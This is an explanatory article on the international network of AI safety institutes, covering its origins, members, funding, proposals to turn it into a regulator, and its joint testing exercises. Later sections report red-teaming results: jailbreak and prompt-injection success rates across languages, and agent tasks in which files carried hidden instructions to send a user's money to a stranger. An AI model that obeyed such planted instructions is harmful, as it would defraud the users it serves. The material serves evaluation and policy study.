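# The AI safety institute network as the intended nucleus of an international regulator

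## The national AI institutes and the network they formed

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. In November 2024, such bodies from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network to work together on testing. Most of them cannot compel or forbid anything, and neither can the network. Some writers and politicians have nonetheless hoped that shared testing would lead to common standards, and then to joint oversight with real authority.

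Since 2025, the British institute has become the AI Security Institute, and the American one has changed its name twice and received a new list of tasks. In December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a change the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

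### Testing and regulating

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. In a simple one, testers give the model a document, ask questions that the document answers, and count the replies that contain claims not found in it. Researchers call this error a closed-domain hallucination. It was one of three topics in the network's first joint test, which experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The other two were general academic knowledge and performance in several languages, according to the *FACT SHEET* on the network's launch from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. The testers found that small differences in method could change the scores, so the stated conditions are part of the result.

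The institutes exist mainly to look for serious dangers in AI models. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four areas for early evaluations: how far a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, what it might do to society through bias or manipulation, how easily users could break its safeguards, and whether it could deceive its operators or copy itself without permission. At the time, most testing of the leading models took place inside the companies that built them, and no outsider could verify the results. The paper also argues that only governments can run tests touching on national security, because these require secret information.

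According to the same paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Ministers conceded that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's abilities, and hoped instead for an early warning system and better-informed decisions by others.

A regulator, by contrast, is a public body with legal power to set or apply binding rules, obtain information and impose consequences. The difference matters most when a company refuses to cooperate, because a regulator can require it to, while a body that only tests must do without the model or wait until its public release. The AI Security Institute gets access to leading models before their release by arrangement with the developers, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page of the US center under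 its current name, also refers to voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception among the network's members because it can demand information from developers and penalise them.

Voluntary access may still depend on the possibility of compulsion. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) judged that being part of government had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refused risked stronger enforcement later. They did not test this. If they are right, a government that credibly rules out regulation also makes it harder for its own institute to negotiate access.

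### From Bletchley to San Francisco

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 and renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, according to Araujo and colleagues. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In November the government made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The occasion was the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

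In a summit session on testing, leaders of ten countries and the European Union met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The UK government published the chair's statement as *Safety Testing* (2023). The governments planned to build their own testing capacity, share results where they safely could, work towards common methods, and "develop in due course shared standards". This sequence already contains much of the later argument for gradual growth, though it stops at standards. Each government remained responsible, under its own law, for ensuring outside evaluations of the frontier models developed on its territory. Countries where companies only sold or deployed those models kept their existing duty to protect their citizens, and could hope to receive the results.

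The United States announced its institute in the same week. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2023), in *At the Direction of President Biden*, placed it within NIST to support an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed a few days before. The institute was to help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and coordinate with similar institutes in allied countries, starting with the British one. Japan set up a third institute in February 2024.

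Araujo and colleagues called these three the "first wave", and their study is the best account of the model before the network existed. They found that all three were technical government institutions with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI, rather than AI policy in general, and no regulatory powers. Each organised its research, standards work and foreign contacts around evaluations. Yet by October 2024 only the British institute had published substantial results from testing particular models. The American institute had detailed plans, and the Japanese one expected to adopt methods developed by others.

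As the next summit opened in Seoul, US Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo announced a plan for a global network of institutes (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). On 21 May 2024, the same ten countries and the European Union that had discussed testing at Bletchley adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. Cooperation "may include" steps such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents, and building evaluations and data sets together. They also wanted their technical methods to be interoperable, so that one country's testers could understand and use another's work, and they intended to promote international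 standards.

Six months later the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the first meeting in San Francisco, and the members launched the network on 21 November 2024 with the American institute as its first chair. NIST described the gathering as a technical working meeting on synthetic content (such as faked images and voices), the testing of general-purpose models, and risk assessment. Governments and charities also promised more than $11 million, each from its own funds, for research on synthetic content. South Korea, for instance, pledged $1.8 million a year for four years through its own institute's programme.

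### The mission statement

The network's founding document is a mission statement of about a page (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The heads of the institutes and offices wrote it, whereas the Seoul statement had come from "world leaders". Political scientists call this kind of arrangement a transgovernmental network, meaning regular cooperation between specialist agencies of different states, usually without a treaty.

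The members described themselves as "technical organisations" that aim to advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions. They chose four areas of work. For research, they plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced systems with outside scientists and share the most relevant results. For testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which may involve joint exercises and sharing results from domestic tests. For guidance, they plan to work towards shared approaches to tasks such as interpreting test results. The fourth area is inclusion, which means giving countries at every level of development access to information and technical tools.

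The statement commits the members to very little. They "plan", "intend" and "hope" to do things, and the passage on each of the four areas includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". All the work is to stay "in line with our mandates", so a member whose government narrows its mandate can do less without breaking any promise. The statement contains no procedure for binding decisions, is not backed by a treaty, and creates no right to inspect a company or a model. Members don't have to share test results or accept anyone else's. There are no provisions for votes, dues, a secretariat or the admission of new members. The founders left governance, structure and the frequency of meetings for discussion in San Francisco, and were still deciding questions of governance at their third in-person meeting, in Vancouver in the summer of 2025.

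But the members also called the four areas "a first step", and they wanted their common technical understanding to support the adoption of interoperable principles and best practices. At least one government read this ambitiously. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the Canadian minister responsible for AI, officials expected the network to contribute to internationally recognised safety standards that could become the backbone of AI safety policy across countries and markets. Each state would still apply those standards itself, which is well short of a joint authority. The American hosts hoped instead that the network would help to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The mission statement suits governments that want common technical methods for stricter oversight as well as those that want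 fewer foreign rules for their companies to meet.

### Ten unlike members

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The AI Security Institute (2026) still listed the same ten after the network met in Seoul in 2026. Germany and Italy were not founders, although both had signed the Seoul statement and *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, included them among potential members. Kenya, the only African member, joined without having signed the statement.

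Some founding members joined the network without an institute. A month before the launch, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something similar, and Australia, Kenya and South Korea were not among them. The network could admit such members because its statement covers "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. Australia announced its institute only in November 2025, a year after helping to found the network, according to Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI Safety Institute*.

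The bodies that did exist varied widely in kind. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre it had funded since 2022. Japan attached its institute to an agency that promotes information technology, and announced that the institute would do no research and development of its own. France's nearest equivalent in 2024 was an evaluation centre run by the national metrology laboratory and Inria, the national institute for computer science. The French government put more weight on innovation than on safety.

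The AI Office differs most from the others. The European Commission created it through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), and its main work is on the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, has a section headed "The EU AI Office is not an AI Safety Institute". The think tank's researchers pointed out that the Commission had given the Office the duties of an institute after the fact. They doubted that one body could win the trust of AI companies while enforcing the law against them, and noted that the Office had still not hired a head for its safety unit more than a hundred days after its launch. That last criticism is now out of date. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members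 of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, a report on a parliamentary answer, puts the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds.

Australia's institute is near the other extreme. The Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR* puts its funding at A$29.8 million over four years. In *AI on a budget*, the journalist Jennifer Dudley-Nicholson compared this with a British budget of about A$120 million a year, some sixteen times the Australian average. She also reported that the institute would advise but not regulate, and that it replaced a planned advisory body that people had expected to lead to mandatory rules for AI. Australia thus moved away from binding rules as it set up its institute.

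Five of the members compare as follows.

| Member | Parent body | Staff and money | Legal footing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | Unit of a ministry, set up by a government policy paper | AI Security Institute; UK government |
| United States | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | About a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024 | Departmental decision in support of an executive order | Araujo and colleagues; U.S. Department of Commerce |
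| European Union | European Commission | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them on safety; €46.5 million to set up | Commission decision, with powers under the AI Act | Agence Europe; Centre for Future Generations |
| Canada | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | Office in a ministry; research through agreements with two outside bodies | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada |
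| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.8 million over four years, then A$7.9 million a year | Unit of a ministry | Parliament of Australia |

Canada has since promised its institute another C$50 million in a new national strategy, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. Differences in funding are easier to fix than differences in legal authority. Of these five bodies, only the AI Office enforces a statute. Ministers or a president gave the others their tasks, and later ministers or presidents can change those tasks without asking a legislature.

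Araujo and colleagues argued that without regulatory powers, the institutes could stay small and expert, hire quickly, and avoid the political fights that come with authority over a large industry. Critics they cite worried about the institutes' narrow focus on safety, their duplication of work done by standards bodies, and a closeness to AI companies that might compromise their impartiality. Turning the institutes into regulators with powers to compel would bring the procedures, appeals and political attention that, on this account, they had benefited from avoiding.

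## What it would mean for the network to become a regulator, and who has proposed it

A nucleus is an existing body from which a later institution takes its staff, methods, members or legal form. The network could serve as one in three ways, which would require very different things of governments.

The network could supply expertise to an international regulator that governments create separately. That regulator would hire people from the institutes, consult them and use their tests. The network could also supply standards, if its members agreed on how to test a model for a particular danger and lawmakers made the method compulsory. Or it could acquire powers of its own, so that its members together could demand access to a model, evaluate it, and order the developer to change or withhold it.

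Suppose several institutes test an unreleased model and find that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, but the developer wants to release it anyway. Somebody with legal power then orders the company to stop. If the network gives the order, it has become a regulator. If another body gives the order, the network is supplying expertise when that body can choose its own tests, and standards when the law obliges it to use the network's tests.

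The EU's AI Office is the exception among the members, but if it gave such an order, it would be using its own powers, not the network's. Without this distinction, it is easy to mistake evidence of one outcome for evidence of another. If a regulator hires scientists from an institute, for instance, we learn little about whether states will ever share authority.

### Proposals for a body with powers

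The idea of building a regulator around a testing laboratory is older than the institutes. In June 2023, five months before Britain announced its institute, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) proposed a national laboratory provisionally called Sentinel. Tony Blair is a former Labour prime minister and William Hague a former Conservative leader. Sentinel would test advanced AI, look for ways to control it, and become the "brain" of both a British regulator and an international one.

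Blair and Hague proposed combining research with regulation because nobody understood the models well enough to write fixed rules for them. Researchers kept finding new abilities in existing models, so a regulator would have to keep investigating what it regulated. Britain would start the laboratory, Sentinel, at once and invite allies to join, without waiting for their agreement. Sentinel would first work on good practice in the leading companies. Within five years it was to "form the international regulatory function", much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Companies might begin by pledging to share details of their models, and international legislation could later make membership compulsory for the largest.

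Blair and Hague's plan treats the laboratory as a nucleus in two different senses. In the first, it is a "brain" that advises a regulator with its own legal authority, and they did recommend a separate British regulator alongside it. In the second, the laboratory forms the international regulatory function, so it exercises authority itself. They wrote much more about building the laboratory than about why states would give it that role.

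Blair and Hague also thought Sentinel would probably fail without enough money to work at the cutting edge. Their reference point was the roughly £1 billion a year that the AI company DeepMind had been spending, about fifteen times the British institute's budget. The institute was never quite Sentinel, however, because it grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which they treated as a separate body.

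A proposal with wider international backing came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Venice in September 2024, two months before the network's launch, the participants agreed on the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). They praised the institutes and asked states to fund them properly, but called them an early step. They proposed that each state next develop an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory, and that an international body bring these authorities together. This body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger a response. Later it could set standards and check whether states enforced them. According to the organisers' summary, *Scientists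 Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants began with emergency measures because highly capable systems might arrive very soon.

The body in the Venice statement would supervise states, and each state would supervise its own companies. The scientists did not name the network as the starting point for this body. The domestic authorities they had in mind would need more power than most institutes have, because developers would have to prove to them that a system would not cross agreed red lines. An institute could grow into such an authority, or a government could set up a new one and keep the institute as its adviser.

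Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, gave the network a more definite role. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described an International AI Agency that would develop safeguards for frontier models, monitor compliance, and help countries to share in the benefits of AI. He set out five phases:

1. The institutes evaluate the next generation of frontier models.
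2. They build up the network, with secure ways to share information and test together.
3. Governments use the AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by simple means such as checking that companies have published the policies they promised.
5. Inspectors audit the largest data centres.

The institutes do most of the work in the first two phases. After that, governments make the policy decisions at summits, and a new agency gradually takes over the monitoring. Belfield explained that if the institutes agree on the steps for evaluating a particular risk, and each country writes those steps into its own rules, "that would be a standard". National regulators could then use evidence from independent testers, such as the institutes, to refuse to authorise a model's release. Belfield's network is therefore a source of standards for national regulators and a foundation for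 the agency, but it does not become the agency.

Belfield's main precedent is the IAEA, whose first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. States later accepted much wider rules and intrusive inspections. Critics have objected that AI is software, which is harder to control than nuclear material. He replied that training a frontier model takes vast amounts of equipment and electricity, which inspectors can find and measure. He conceded that the case for his scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, removed the need for such large installations.

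*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes making each institute an independent national regulator that licenses three activities: training models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a measure of total computation), running very large data centres, and building applications on licensed models. A board could order a model to be shut down. The regulator would also enforce bans, for example on AI systems that improve other AI systems, and could delete the systems of companies that broke the bans.

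Under this plan the institutes would pass the test for being regulators, but the network would not, because ten national regulators that meet regularly are still separate authorities, each applying its own law. Scholefield, Martin and Barten go further by proposing a treaty under which a network of institutes could itself pause the development of a model.

### A stronger network without powers

Other writers wanted the network to do more without becoming a regulator. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, writing for CSIS shortly before the San Francisco meeting, made nine recommendations. They advised the members to finish a few projects well, meet about every six months, and develop a common approach to testing. They also said that members that contributed more money and expertise should have more say, and that new members should first show that they had something to contribute.

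Allen and Adamson thought of common definitions and methods as a measuring stick. Governments would use the same scale to judge how robust a model was, but each would decide for itself how robust a model had to be, as they already do with the safety of cars and aircraft. A company would not have to prove its product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions. This is what they meant by regulatory interoperability, and it requires no common regulator.

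Allen and Adamson did see a way for the network's work to become binding. The EU's AI Office had to draw up a code of practice for the developers of the most capable models, almost all of them American, and it might borrow the network's methods if they were ready in time. They considered this a reason for the United States to lead the network, since it could then influence the rules that Europe applied to American companies. Microsoft, which had an interest in those rules, supported their report.

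They suggested modelling the institutes on the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests new cars and awards them up to five stars. Manufacturers advertise good ratings, so safety helps sell cars. The comparison is incomplete, because the agency also sets binding vehicle standards and can order recalls.

*Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, drew on a 2024 report by The Future Society, a non-profit. It recommends a secretariat for the network and discusses mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test result without repeating the test. The secretariat could rotate among the members, have a permanent home in one country, or sit within an organisation such as the UN or the OECD. The last option would bring legal immunity and a fair way of sharing costs, but also slower procedures, which might make it harder for companies to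 provide access to their models.

None of these secretariats would have enforcement powers, but a permanent one would supply some of what a regulator needs, such as a staff and a budget. Without a secretariat, states that wanted to delegate a power to the network would have no one to delegate it to. *Safer together* also warns the institutes against relying on one another too heavily in critical areas, because a political shift or diplomatic quarrel could end the cooperation.

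### Whose intention?

None of the proposals for a body with powers came from a government in the network. The closest a member's leader came to stating the aim was in June 2023, before the network or any institute existed, when Sunak (2023) said in *PM London Tech Week speech* that he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home, of global AI safety regulation". The prime minister named no global regulator and described no powers for one, though The Independent's *Sunak to pitch UK as ‘geographical home’ of AI regulation* took the remark as a bid to host one, which is a natural reading. He made the remark just after mentioning the summit Britain would host at Bletchley, in a passage on cooperation between countries and AI companies.

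By November the UK government had ruled out regulatory powers for its own institute. It still expected the institute to "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance", and suggested that it might develop ways to check compliance with British or foreign rules. The institute is now called the AI Security Institute and is part of the Cabinet Office. Its present mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

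American officials were more ambiguous. When Gina Raimondo announced the plan for a network in May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce spoke of a new phase of coordination on "science and governance". At the launch that November, Raimondo went further, saying in *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." Enforcing such a rule would require a body that can refuse to certify a system and keep it off the market. Yet in the same speech she said the American institute was not a regulator. She praised its voluntary testing with OpenAI and Anthropic and said its work helped to avoid "overly burdensome regulation".

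Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, had explained a few months earlier why it did not regulate. In an interview published as CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), she said that frontier models were so new, and changing so fast, that her institute had to be nimble. She wanted a "gold standard" for testing, which companies would have their own reasons to adopt because an accident could set back the whole industry.

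One prominent call for binding international rules came from within a member country. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed the French AI summit, wanted a World AI Organisation to define binding standards for AI systems and how they are audited. The idea came from France's national AI commission, and the organisation would be separate from the network.

"Intended" therefore describes the hopes of people outside the network. No member government appears to have said that the network should become an international regulator, and the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes doesn't include that aim. Officials who privately hoped for more had a reason to keep quiet, because most institutes relied on companies' goodwill for access to their models. But because ministers never stated the aim, their successors can drop it without explanation.

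### The argument for gradual growth

The network could still grow into something that its founders did not plan. The argument that it will do so owes most to Belfield, although he did not put it in quite this form. It has four premises:

1. Shared tests give comparable results.
2. Comparable results support common standards.
3. Common standards make joint oversight workable.
4. Once joint oversight is workable, states will grant the authority for it.

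All four conditions must hold for the network to become a regulator, but it could be a nucleus in a weaker sense if only some do. If only the first two hold, it can still supply standards to national regulators. An institute can lend its expertise to a new regulator even if its results never match those of any other institute.

The first premise is mainly technical. Two institutes that examine the same model for the same danger should get results similar enough for each to rely on the other's work. Governments would then save money and scarce staff, and companies would not have to give the same information and access to one institute after another. The network can run joint tests to find out whether such agreement is possible.

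Premise 2 contains a technical step and a political one. A standard for frontier models needs a method of measurement and, if it is to restrict anything, a limit that a model may not exceed. Comparable results help with the method but do not determine how much risk a government should accept, and countries could use the measuring stick that Allen and Adamson described while disagreeing about this indefinitely. Belfield left the limits to the AI summits. Governments had said in Seoul that they planned to identify the thresholds at which risks would become severe, and he hoped later summits would turn these into detailed standards.

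For premise 3, an overseer needs to know whether developers are following the standards. The Venice scientists doubted that testing alone could establish this, because it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They wanted developers of the most capable systems to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Independent auditors would examine the safety cases, and monitoring would continue after release. States would also need ways to verify the claims of developers and of one another. The scientists thought that research on safety and verification deserved funding equal to a significant share of the world's spending on AI research and development. If they are right, the institutes would still lack much of what joint oversight requires even if they agreed on all their tests.

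The fourth premise is Belfield's prediction that cooperation would create pressure for more cooperation, since a country that holds its companies to strict rules will want to be sure that others are not undercutting it. Critics of an IAEA for AI had pointed out that the major powers agreed about the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree about the danger from AI. Belfield answered that evaluations would help settle the question by providing independent evidence on how dangerous the models are.

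But Belfield and the Venice scientists would add trade restrictions to this pressure. He suggested that only countries with certified regulation be allowed to import the most advanced AI chips, and they suggested making market access depend on compliance with global standards. Both measures require governments that already want joint oversight enough to restrict trade for it, and that willingness is part of what the fourth premise is supposed to explain. The few countries that control the chip supply could use it to bring in the rest, so not every government would have to be willing at the outset. The prediction then depends on those few, above all the United States.

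Successful testing could also make the network less likely to become a regulator. Raimondo recommended voluntary testing partly as a way to avoid heavier regulation. If the network gave governments reliable warnings and spared companies repeated tests, it might satisfy both, and governments would then have less reason to create an authority with the power to compel companies.

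## From separate tests to comparable results

The argument for gradual growth starts from the premise that institutes that work together get comparable results. The need for global testing methods was a theme of the network's launch meeting, as Swift (2024) reported in *Need for global AI safety-testing harmony voiced at initial meeting*. By then, three members had already tried testing the same model.

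"Comparable" can mean that two institutes test a model separately and get the same score, apart from chance differences. It can also mean that their scores differ, but each describes its method fully enough for the other to work out why. A government that wants to rely on a foreign result without repeating the test needs matching scores. Explaining a mismatch mainly helps the testers, who can then try to remove it.

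### Why scores differ

To test a chatbot, an institute can send it questions and grade the replies. Testing an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, takes more preparation. When the American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they wrote a program that sent the model a description of a task, a list of tools, and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with a command, which the program ran on an isolated virtual computer. The program then added the outcome to the record and prompted the model for the next step. On the American hacking tasks, this continued until the model found the solution or had produced 100 messages. The institutes warned that their results depended on the design of this program (US AISI and UK AISI 2024). The early version of o1 they received had trouble calling tools, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover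 from errors. Testers who skipped that work might well have measured weaker performance.

Scores also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. An agent with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰). On 40 hacking challenges, o1 scored 35% when the American testers averaged over all attempts, and 45% when they counted every challenge it solved at least once in ten attempts. The gap is fairly small because o1 never solved 22 of the challenges and usually solved the other 18. An attacker who can see whether a break-in has worked will try again if it fails, so the higher score may be the better guide to danger.

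Scores also depend on the language of the questions and on the grader. Institutes often use a second model to grade the answers, which may be more lenient than a human expert, and experts themselves disagree. Every score is also based on a limited sample of tasks.

### When a gap could be chance

Suppose two institutes test the same model, each with 100 different tasks of the same kind. One finds that the model succeeds on 40% of them, the other on 52%. Some of the gap may come from the particular tasks that each institute happened to choose. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies for this reason. For a success rate p on n tasks, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two independent scores, we add the two terms before taking the root:

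√(0.40 × 0.60/100 + 0.52 × 0.48/100) ≈ 0.07

The standard error of the difference is thus about 7 points, so the 12-point gap is 1.7 standard errors. If the two institutes' methods were equivalent, chance would still produce a gap at least this wide about 9% of the time, so the institutes could not be sure that they disagreed. With 400 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points. Chance would then produce such a gap less than 0.1% of the time, and the institutes should look for another cause. Halving the error took four times as many tasks, which adds a lot of running time when each task takes an agent hours.

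When two institutes' results differ, testing on more tasks reduces the role of chance but does not show what else caused the gap. In their technical report on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explained that their error margins mainly reflect the choice of tasks. If one institute writes better prompts than the other, the resulting gap will remain however many tasks they add. Two institutes can largely remove chance differences in task selection by using the same tasks, as the network did in its joint exercises. Any large gap that remains must then come mostly from differences in method.

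### November 2024: one model, three scores

For the first exercise, the three institutes testing Llama 3.1 405B met weekly in October and November 2024. They used public benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with standard scoring. They knew two were probably too easy to tell the best models apart, but they wanted to learn how to test together. The scores below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

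| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score | Prompt for the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

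On the mathematics test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to two differences in how they ran the test. They had set different limits on the length of the reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answer in different ways. Once they corrected these differences, Singapore's score came within 0.2 points of the American one.

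On the reading test, which includes questions that the passage does not answer, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt and scored more than 9 points higher than the British team on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Neither team made an error, since improving the prompt is appropriate for testing what a model can do at its best, but perhaps not for testing how it serves an ordinary user. The teams found it helpful to report a range of scores across several ways of prompting.

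Only the American institute ran the remaining benchmark, which tested general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had supplied worked examples only in English, so they could not tell how much of the difference came from their method.

Of all the exercises, the mathematics result supports the first premise most clearly, because separate teams disagreed, found the reason, and then nearly agreed. They could do this because every team had access to the model, the questions and the code. Institutes that test whether models can help with biological weapons may not be free to share their questions and logs this way.

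### February 2025: ten languages

The second exercise, which the network presented around the Paris summit, tested models in ten languages. The institutes of Singapore and Japan led the main part, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part. The two models were Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, whose weights anyone can download. The 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime, and "jailbreaking", or attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The members translated the prompts into nine languages besides English, though they translated only part of the set into a few of these. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, a third model graded the answers, and native speakers at the institutes checked the grades.

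The full results are in Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. Reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, though the paper does not identify which model received which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, although privacy safeguards were stronger in some other languages. The Japanese team found a much larger gap for prompt injection, in which a user inserts instructions meant to override the model's original ones. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. A national institute that tested only in English could therefore honestly rate a model much safer than an institute that tested it in Japanese would.

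The automatic grader was a bigger problem. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Most often, it accepted an answer that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. One user wanted to run a DNA test on a lock of someone else's hair. The model explained what the test would require and advised consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, the grader missed 40 of the 81 answers from one model that reviewers considered unacceptable, and 19 of 30 from the other. If every institute had relied on this grader, they might have produced closely matching scores that were all wrong.

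Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Canadian reviewers objected to a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Korean reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves less than a fifth for differences between graders. Some differences between graders come from law and culture, so better instructions for reviewers would not remove them all.

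The figures have other weaknesses. They come from a single run in each language, after trial runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent. Some languages had very few reviewers, and Telugu had only one. The reviewers could also see the automatic grade and which model they were judging, and the Japanese team recommended hiding both in future.

The British institute led a smaller part of the exercise, which tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. It used Cybench, the set of 40 challenges that the Americans had given to o1, and a French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea translated tasks, and the American institute helped with the analysis. This time the members agreed on the prompts before they began, and all used the British institute's Inspect software. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies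 for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved them time reconciling their results.

Most of the consistency in the second exercise came from having Singapore run the tests for everyone. This made the scores comparable across languages, but we learned little about whether ten institutes working separately would agree.

### July 2025: AI agents

The members published their third exercise in July 2025, when they met in Vancouver. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists the same nine participants as the main part of the second exercise. The American institute, which had changed its name the month before, was not one of them, but the hacking tests used its version of Cybench.

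*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Singapore-led study of fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents. The study covered nine languages, with 156 tasks in each. The agents used simulated tools, so no real person could be defrauded. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed only by refusing. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it didn't obey. The remaining tasks weren't malicious but were risky or vague, such as sending a message when two contacts had the same name. The agent passed these by asking which contact the user meant, or by otherwise finishing the job without harm.

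Averaged across the languages, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%. These scores were well below those for conversation in the second exercise, though the models and tasks were different. Across both models, the pass rate was about 40% in English and 37% in Hindi. With 156 tasks, the standard error of a single score near 40% is about 4 points, so the 3-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between the two languages.

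The scores were also hard to interpret. On leaks of sensitive information, the smaller model scored 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team had seen many failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the agent was worse at following the attacker's instructions in that language. The team expected the model to become less safe as its Farsi improved. France's team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks was "extremely difficult to interpret" and recommended a separate rate for each type of task.

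Two other models graded the agents and disagreed with the human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of tasks. In one task, an agent had to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the grading models rated the request as harmless. The human reviewers also found some tasks difficult because they had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The testers recommended settling such questions before grading begins.

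The British institute led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. It ran the tests with the Australian institute and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two openly available models, "Model E" and "Model F", the 40 challenges in Cybench and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode, then changed one setting at a time.

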